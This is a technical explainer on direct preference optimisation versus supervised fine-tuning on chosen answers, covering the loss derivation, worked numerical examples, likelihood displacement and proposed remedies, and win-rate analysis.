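# Direct preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers: what the pairs add, what blind ratings show, and how length and refusals shift

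## Preference pairs, supervised fine-tuning and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to the same prompt, one that a rater preferred (the chosen answer) and one that the rater did not (the rejected answer). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older and simpler method, trains the model to make a single target answer to each prompt more probable. A developer with a set of preference pairs can therefore discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the chosen ones (chosen-only SFT), or keep both and run DPO.

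Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers as human raters would, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This requires several models and repeated sampling of new answers. DPO uses ordinary gradient-based training on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it needs neither the reward model nor the sampling.

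Everything below uses the same example pair. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", the chosen answer is "About ten minutes" and the rejected answer is "About three minutes". The label is a relative judgement that ranks ten minutes above three for this prompt. A rater would have had to choose one of the answers even if both had been bad.

### The probability of an answer, and the SFT loss

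A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

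Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, T is the number of tokens in y, and π is the policy, the usual name for a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the starting model gives "About" a probability of 0.5, then "ten" 0.2, "minutes" 0.9, and stopping there 0.8. The product is 0.072. Products like this become tiny for answers of realistic length, so the methods use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the chosen answer is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 − 0.22, or −2.63. The rejected answer has "three" in place of "ten". If "three" has a probability of 0.3 and the other probabilities are unchanged, the whole answer has a probability of 0.108 and a log-probability of −2.23, so the starting model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the chosen one.

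SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the target answers, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. For the egg question, the loss starts at 2.63. If training doubles the probability of "ten" to 0.4, the probability of the chosen answer rises to 0.144 and the loss falls to 1.94. The formula does not include the rejected answer, "About three minutes".

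### From a reward to a preference

To use the rejected answer, DPO needs a rule that connects a rater's choice to some underlying measure of quality. It takes the rule from the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. The model gives each answer a reward r, a number that nobody observes directly, and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two rewards:

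$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

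This is a modelling assumption, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) states. A single reward function has to represent every rater's preferences. That seems harmless for egg timings but much less so for tone or politics, where raters want different things. Liu and colleagues list among the weaknesses of standard DPO that it treats preferences as uniform and can tilt the model towards the majority of raters.

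### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues began with the objective that RLHF already used:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The trained policy should earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen reference policy, π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, taken over answers that the trained policy writes. The setting β determines how heavily this divergence is penalised. The derivation then takes three steps.

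1. The policy that solves this problem has a known form. It takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) runs over every answer the model could write, which makes it too expensive to compute.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The reward is now an expression in two language models and the awkward constant.
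3. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so both carry the same Z(x), and it cancels.

What remains of the reward is its first term, the implicit reward, which a developer can compute from the two models alone:

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting the implicit rewards of the two answers into Bradley-Terry gives a probability that a rater prefers the chosen one. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

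$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)\right]$$

The symbols do the following work:

- y_w and y_l are the chosen and the rejected answer (w for winning, l for losing).
- π_θ is the policy in training, and its weights are the only thing that changes.
- π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT checkpoint from which DPO starts. Because of the division, the loss depends on how far an answer's probability has moved since then, and not on how probable it was to begin with.
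- β multiplies each log-ratio, and so sets how much implicit reward a given movement away from the reference earns.
- σ turns the gap between the two implicit rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), whichever answer the model favours. Suppose DPO then doubles the probability of "About ten minutes", from 0.072 to 0.144, and halves that of "About three minutes", from 0.108 to 0.054. The log-ratios become +0.69 and −0.69, a gap of 1.39. With β at 1, the implied probability that a rater prefers ten minutes is 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the same change gives a probability of only 53%, and the loss barely falls, to 0.63. To reach 80% at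 that setting, training would have to multiply the odds of the chosen over the rejected answer by about a million. A smaller β therefore both allows and encourages larger departures from the reference, because the loss flattens later.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions, because for any reward consistent with Bradley-Terry, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The proof does not show how the loss changes each answer's own probability in practice, which depends on the loss's gradients and optimal policy.

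Ideally, the answers in the preference pairs come from the SFT model that serves as the reference. Where no such model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by running SFT on the chosen answers, so that the reference would at least resemble the data. Some DPO results therefore already include SFT on the chosen answers as a first stage.

### Where DPO sits in current recipes

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on raw text. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, describes the typical recipe as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO usually after SFT. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, follow that order. In both, the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such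 as whether code passes its tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.1 on their reasoning benchmarks after all three stages and 71.9 without DPO, though each figure comes from one run. They also noted that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning. Outside reasoning models, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also left out DPO in *Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon for a 106-billion-parameter model, and followed SFT with seven stages of reinforcement learning. For the final stage, they took only the prompts from a well-known preference dataset and scored the model's own fresh answers with a reward model, because they wanted to train on those answers rather than on a fixed set of pairs.

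### Three comparisons that go by the same name

"DPO against SFT" can refer to three different experiments, and they do not answer the same question.

Chosen-only SFT against DPO from the same starting model is the comparison that bears on whether the rejected answers add anything, because both methods use the same prompts and chosen answers but only DPO uses the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues ran this comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, starting both methods from one SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. Chosen-only SFT did not significantly improve on the starting model. Ettinger and colleagues found a wider gap with a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the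 pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the chosen answers, which came from another company's 32-billion-parameter model, were weaker than the data the checkpoint had already been trained on.

DPO differs from plain SFT in using both rejected answers and a reference policy, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Some of the 8.4-point gap between the two Olmo runs could therefore come from the reference policy rather than the rejected answers. An SFT run with a penalty for moving away from the starting model would help separate the two effects. Without one, it seems safest to attribute the gap to DPO as a whole.

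The standard recipe makes it easy to compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, which shows whether the extra stage is worth having. In another single-run test, Ettinger and colleagues measured 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after SFT and DPO. That gain alone is weak evidence of what rejected answers add, because the extra stage also brought more training, some new prompts and a new set of chosen answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tried to make the comparison fairer by fixing the total number of training examples, up to 20,000, and varying the share that went to each stage. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, a larger share of preference data usually helped. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. These results are useful for deciding what data to buy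 for models under 10 billion parameters, but they don't isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because the SFT examples and the preference pairs were separate data.

SFT usually cannot be skipped before DPO. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models (models fresh from the initial training), school mathematics improved only modestly, even with 10,000 pairs. The base model often answered with a bare word or phrase, and because it was also the reference, DPO penalised the move to step-by-step working. Lowering β helped slightly. Using under a tenth of the budget for SFT first helped far more, with gains of 15 to 20% on mathematical benchmarks. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), on models that call software tools, and *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025), on reasoning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, also report worse results without SFT. A poor score in this kind of experiment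 reflects the model's starting point and is not evidence that rejected answers are useless.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found an exception. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. In single runs, SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. The scores are close because the task has only two possible labels, so the wrong one can be inferred from the right one and the pair adds no information to the SFT example. In the egg example, the rejected answer does add information, because the chosen answer, "About ten minutes", does not show which wrong answer the model is prone to give.

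### Two uses of pairwise judgements

People and models compare pairs of answers both before and after training, and the two uses are easy to confuse because the task looks the same. Before training, the rater's judgement labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. After training, the rater tests a finished model by comparing its answers with another model's or with a fixed set of reference answers. Rafailov and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. They trained on human preferences between summaries, then had human volunteers compare the finished DPO model's summaries with those of a model trained by RLHF. The volunteers preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time.

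Either kind of judgement can be blind, meaning that the rater sees the two answers in random order and does not know which model or method produced them. A blind test can follow training on labels that were not blind. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, no rater compared the answers. Ettinger and colleagues marked the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected, based only on which model wrote each one. Some developers do the reverse, training on careful blind labels and then judging the result knowing which model is which. Agreement between raters, commonly measured with kappa, also has to be checked separately for the labels and for the test.

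One experiment can also combine the two uses. In their dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the chosen answers in the held-out part of the preference dataset. Chosen-only SFT trains a model to imitate this kind of answer, so a model that did so perfectly could expect no better than an even score.

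## What each loss does to the probabilities of answers

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which moves them against the gradient of the loss. For a single preference pair, the two gradients are:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

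An SFT step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer, y_w. A DPO step also pushes down the log-probability of the rejected answer, y_l. It scales both pushes by β and by a weight, σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), which is the probability that a rater would prefer the rejected answer if the implicit rewards, r̂, were right.

The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises above the rejected answer's. Once DPO has doubled the probability of the right egg answer and halved that of the wrong one, the weight is 0.2 with β at 1. With β at 0.1 it is still 0.47, so the pair moves the model almost as strongly as it did at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could make the model degenerate. SFT has no equivalent weight, and a chosen answer's effect on the model shrinks only as its own probability approaches 1.

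SFT also raises the probability of words that the two answers share. Both egg answers begin with "About", so making that word more probable raises the probability of the wrong answer as well as the right one. In DPO, the increase from the chosen answer and the decrease from the rejected one cancel exactly for "About", because the word follows the same prompt in both. Most of the remaining update changes the probability of "ten" relative to "three".

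### Where each loss would end up

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution over answers, the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces π_w, the distribution of chosen answers. If 30% of the chosen answers to a prompt are long, the ideal SFT model also gives a long answer 30% of the time.

DPO's optimum depends on the reference policy and on π_l, the distribution of rejected answers, as well. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives it as:

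$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from π_w and π_l, the formula follows from considering any two answers, a and b.

1. The pair with a chosen and b rejected occurs with frequency A = π_w(a)π_l(b). The reverse pair occurs with frequency B = π_w(b)π_l(a).
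2. Let d be the lead of a's implicit reward over b's. Together the two pairs contribute −A log σ(d) − B log σ(−d) to the loss, which is lowest when d = log(A/B).
3. That value equals log[π_w(a)/π_l(a)] − log[π_w(b)/π_l(b)]. An implicit reward of log(π_w/π_l), plus any constant, therefore gives the best d for every pair of answers at once.
4. The implicit reward is also β log(π/π_ref). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for π gives the formula.

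This result does not require the Bradley-Terry model, but its independence assumption is more of a problem. In ordinary preference data, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one, so whether an answer is rejected depends on what it was compared with. Suppose a model writes a and b equally often, and raters prefer a to b 80% of the time. Counting the pairs in which both answers are the same, a makes up 65% of the chosen answers and 35% of the rejected ones. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a over b by about 3.4. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives the exact rule under Bradley-Terry, in which the optimal odds are the reference odds times the raters' preference odds to the power 1/β. That rule multiplies the odds by 4, so in this example the independence formula gets the direction of the change right but makes it somewhat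 too small. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that with neither assumption, DPO still has a single optimum but generally no closed formula for it.

An invented example shows how far apart the two optima can be. A reference model gives short, medium and long answers to some prompt with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares of these lengths are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 among the chosen answers, and 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 among the rejected ones. The ratio π_w/π_l is then 0.6 for short answers, 1.14 for medium and 2 for long. The last column of the table treats each length as a single answer.

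| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Average log-probability of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | −1.17 |
| SFT optimum | 30% | 40% | 30% | −1.09 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 29% | 33% | 38% | −1.11 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 13% | 29% | 58% | −1.27 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% | −5.42 |

Medium answers are the most common among the chosen ones, but at β = 0.1 the DPO optimum hardly ever produces one. The exponent 1/β is then 10, which turns a ratio of 2 into 1,024 but a ratio of 1.14 into less than 4. SFT reproduces the share of long answers among the chosen ones, while DPO amplifies the ratio of that share to their share among the rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about length. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the typical range for β, so the bottom row is closest to common practice.

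DPO and SFT have the same optimum when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, because π_l then cancels π_ref and leaves π_w. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also proves that DPO is approximately equivalent to SFT when the rejected answers come from the model as it trains.

### Why real training stops short

In a finite dataset, almost every answer occurs only once, either as chosen or as rejected, so the ratio π_w/π_l is infinite or zero and the loss can always fall a little further. Real DPO runs stop well short of this optimum. For example, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, made a single pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.0000006.

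*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured the shortfall by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models of the time scored 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimisation of the preference objective would have achieved. DPO rarely corrected a pair that the reference model ranked wrongly, because the loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference. In the egg example, the wrong answer starts out 1.5 times as probable as the right one, and with β at 0.1 the ranking flips once the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.67. The initial gap can be far larger for long answers. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 50 higher, the loss must fall below 0.007 before the ranking flips.

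Training therefore moves a model towards the optimum, but an ordinary run stops well short of it. In the length example, the model would give long answers more often than before, but far less than 99% of the time.

### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it does not fix the probability of either answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the chosen answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. The DPO loss is then as low as it can go, yet the model writes some other answer 90% of the time.

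A less extreme case has three possible answers. The chosen one starts at a probability of 0.5, the rejected one at 0.3, and a third, which is not in the data, at 0.2. After training, the chosen answer has fallen to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.001, so the third has risen to 0.799. The chosen answer's log-ratio is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and the rejected answer's is log(0.001/0.3), or −5.70. The difference is 4.79, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.48. The SFT loss on the chosen answer would have risen from 0.69 to 1.61.

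In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In the example, whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic depends on how good the third answer is.

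Displacement can be part of DPO's optimum. In the length example, the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls from −1.17 under the reference to −5.42 at the optimum with β at 0.1. Displacement is also likely when the reference has already had SFT on the same chosen answers. Once that SFT has reached its optimum, the average log-probability of those answers is as high as it can be, so any further movement has to lower it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists the initial SFT stage among the explanations researchers have proposed, along with limited model capacity, interference between training examples, and similarity between chosen and rejected answers.

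### Interference between similar answers

A single training step shows why resemblance matters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to:

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

For SFT, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to ‖g_w‖², which is never negative. DPO subtracts g_w · g_l from ‖g_w‖². If g_w · g_l is positive, the weight changes that make the rejected answer less probable also make the chosen answer less probable. If g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², the chosen answer becomes less probable overall.

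Yang and colleagues computed the sign of this interference term on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 compared answers from different models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT, the term was positive for 71.4% of pairs. They attributed this to the similarity of the answers; in one pair, the chosen and rejected answers were both "Female." A positive term weakens the upward push on the chosen answer's probability, but does not by itself make that probability fall.

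Displacement from a single pair also requires shared weights. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen answer's probability could only rise. A language model instead converts the prompt into a vector called the hidden state. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and the token's own vector (its unembedding), so changing the hidden state changes every score.

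In a simplified example, the unembeddings have only one coordinate, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. If a developer uses DPO to train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", the hidden state moves towards agreement, because "No" is 1 higher than "Never". A move of 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

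Razin and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers and repeated the test with ten different prompts. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly harmless because much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes" with different capitals or spacing. Because each run used one prompt and one-token answers, these falls could not have been caused by interference between training examples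 or by the length of the answers.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. This is the expression for a single step with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's log-probability. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the hidden states directly, but the prediction held when the researchers ran DPO on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. Groups with higher scores lost more chosen log-probability, and the chosen answers became more probable in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not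 predict the losses.

The displacement in the example above, where the third answer's probability rises, conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that an answer absent from the preference data keeps its probability during DPO. The proof misses this rise because it adjusts each answer's log-ratio separately and does not require the probabilities to sum to 1.

### Pushing down answers that are already rare

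A second mechanism appears later in training. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) points out that the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected answer as training succeeds. Once the chosen answer's probability has doubled relative to the reference model and the rejected answer's has halved, a small absolute change in the rejected answer's ratio moves the loss four times as much as the same change in the chosen answer's. The loss keeps pushing the rejected answer down strongly even when its probability is already low.

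Pushing down the rejected answer can also make the chosen answer less probable. Suppose the model's most probable answer has a probability of 0.7, the chosen answer 0.25 and the rejected answer 0.05. A step that only pushes down the rejected answer also raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the leading answer gains most. With a step size of 1, the leading answer rises to 0.81, while the chosen answer falls to 0.18 and the rejected one to 0.01. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why confidence in chosen answers eventually decays during DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced a similar shift in ordinary logistic regression, which suggests that the cause is the downward push rather than anything particular to language models.

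On a single pair, DPO's upward push on the chosen answer counteracts this effect. Over thousands of pairs that update the same weights, the side effects accumulate and can outweigh that push.

### Displacement in ordinary training runs

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. The average log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, even on pairs held out from training.

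Once a chosen answer starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that, in the setting it studied, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in each of the next three.

Some reports use the term more loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen answers under DPO peaked early and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. A positive implicit reward means the chosen answers were still more probable than under the reference model. They had lost some of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem than ending below the starting point.

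### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues propose DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1 to weaken the downward push. They show that, over one training step, this raises the chosen answer's log-probability compared with plain DPO whenever the interference term is positive, but it also reduces the margin between the two answers. At low values of f, the trained model gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in fewer of the held-out pairs. With f set to 1.05, which strengthens the push, Llama 3 soon began producing unreadable text.

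With f at 0.95, perplexity on the held-out chosen answers was 4.475, against 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so DPO-Shift gave a typical token of a chosen answer a probability of about 0.22 and DPO gave it about 0.05. The effect on rated quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions on which GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10, the results were:

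| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| Best of 16 DPO-Shift settings | 6.738 | 7.044 |

Only 7 of the 16 DPO-Shift settings beat DPO with Llama 3, and only 3 with Qwen 2. The best of 16 scores would probably beat a single DPO score even if the method made no difference. DPO-Shift did better in a second test, but there the judge also considered how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method built to keep chosen answers probable. DPO clearly improved on SFT alone even though the chosen answers became less probable, so a fall in their probability is a poor measure of quality by itself.

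Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is a more direct remedy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the combined loss as:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

|y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and α sets the strength of the added term. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) shows that adding this term amounts to running DPO while keeping the average log-probability of the chosen answers above a floor. In the three-answer example, if each answer is a single token, the move from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the DPO part of the loss by 0.21 and raises the SFT part by 0.92α. If α is above about 0.23, the move raises the total loss, so training would no longer favour it.

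Evidence on adding an SFT term to DPO is mixed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little displacement when the loss included an SFT term, but did not test whether more would have occurred without it. In a safety experiment in which DPO had lowered refusal rates, Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by adding an SFT term, though removing the pairs with high CHES scores worked better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term to DPO roughly halved scores on its two measures of alignment, from 9.37 to 4.25 and from 16.77 to 8.45. An SFT term pulls the model back towards copying the chosen answers, so the quality of those answers limits how much it can help.

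Other proposals weaken the push against rejected answers that are already very improbable, as in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, or strengthen the pull towards the reference model for chosen answers that have lost probability. All these proposals warrant caution, because in a 2026 comparison by Li, cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple testing.

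### Does a lower loss mean a higher win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, judge both losses by the win rate, the probability that a rater prefers an answer from the trained model to one from a chosen opponent. Their analysis assumes no ties. They prove that the win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only measure that is consistent with both what raters prefer and how often the model writes each answer. They then examine whether every improvement in a training objective raises the win rate, and whether the objective's optimum reaches the highest win rate available.

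DPO fails the first test, as the three-answer example shows. Assume that raters prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one 80% of the time, and either of them to the third answer 90% of the time. After training, the third answer's probability is 0.799, and the model's win rate against its starting point has fallen from 50% to about 28%, even though the DPO loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.48. Training on a fixed dataset does not penalise bad answers that appear in none of its pairs. Collecting fresh answers throughout training would remove that cause, but Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss could still improve without the win rate improving, because fitting the probabilities of raters' choices is a different goal from winning comparisons.

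DPO does pass a version of the second test. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, it has the same optimum as RLHF, and this optimum has the highest suitably scaled win rate for its distance from the reference model. As the penalty on that distance shrinks, the optimum approaches the highest possible win rate.

Chosen-only SFT fails both tests. Zhang and Ranganath calculated how far it can go when both answers in each pair come from the starting model. Let m(y) be the average probability that answer y beats another answer from that model. The ideal SFT model's win rate over its starting point is:

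$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_y\, m(y)\big]$$

The variance is taken over the answers the starting model writes to a given prompt. In the example, m is 0.67 for the chosen answer, 0.43 for the rejected one and 0.18 for the third, which gives a variance of 0.036 and a win rate of 57%. A model that always wrote the best answer would win 67% of the time. SFT falls short of this because it imitates every answer that won a comparison, including mediocre answers that happened to be paired with worse ones. If all the starting model's answers are equally good, the variance is zero and SFT gains nothing. Stricter selection, such as generating many answers and keeping only the best for SFT, can raise the limit.

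In practice, Zhang and Ranganath found SFT the easiest of the three methods to optimise and RLHF the hardest, roughly the reverse of their order of merit. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two public preference datasets, using a trained judge model to relabel the pairs and score the results. They compared predicted and observed win rates on one of the datasets. SFT came close to its predicted win rate, as did DPO when β was large. DPO fell short when β was small, and RLHF fell well short. The gradients may explain this, since SFT has a fixed target and no downward push on rejected answers, whereas a small β gives DPO a distant target and lets the side effects build up more. The experiment covers one small model, and real raters are noisier than a judge model that scores its own labels.

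Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO-trained model by win rate instead of by loss. The version with the lowest DPO loss could write worse answers than an earlier version.

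## When DPO adds little to fine-tuning on the chosen answers

Theory predicts that rejected answers add almost nothing when the chosen answers are fixed in advance and the model in training writes a new rejected answer to each prompt. Nobody compares the two answers in this setup, and the model's answer counts as rejected only because the model wrote it.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Yu Pan and colleagues, analyses this setting as a simplified form of online DPO. The term usually refers to a procedure in which the model writes two new answers and a judge picks the better one. The judge's choices add new information throughout training, so the result below does not apply to that procedure.

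### Why the model's own answers cancel out

When the rejected answers come from the current model, Pan and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

DPO weights each pair by σ(z), where z is the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's. Starting from this weight, the derivation shows that the DPO gradient in this case is β/2 times the sum of the SFT gradient on the chosen answers and a pull towards the reference policy.

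1. Near z = 0, the weight is close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4.
2. The constant 1/2 gives every pair the same weight. The upward push on the chosen answers is then β/2 times the SFT gradient, and the downward push on the rejected answers averages to zero.
3. The z/4 part gives more weight to rejected answers that have gained probability since the reference, so DPO pushes those down hardest. On average, this produces the pull towards the reference. It also slightly changes the strength of the push on the chosen answers.

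The cancellation in the second step happens because probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the model answers the egg question with "About ten minutes" 60% of the time and "About three minutes" 40% of the time, and that each answer has its own adjustable score. With a step size of 1, pushing down a sampled "ten" lowers its score by 0.4, and pushing down a sampled "three" raises the score of "ten" by 0.6. The average change for "ten" is −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or zero. Pushing down the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them therefore favours none of them on average.

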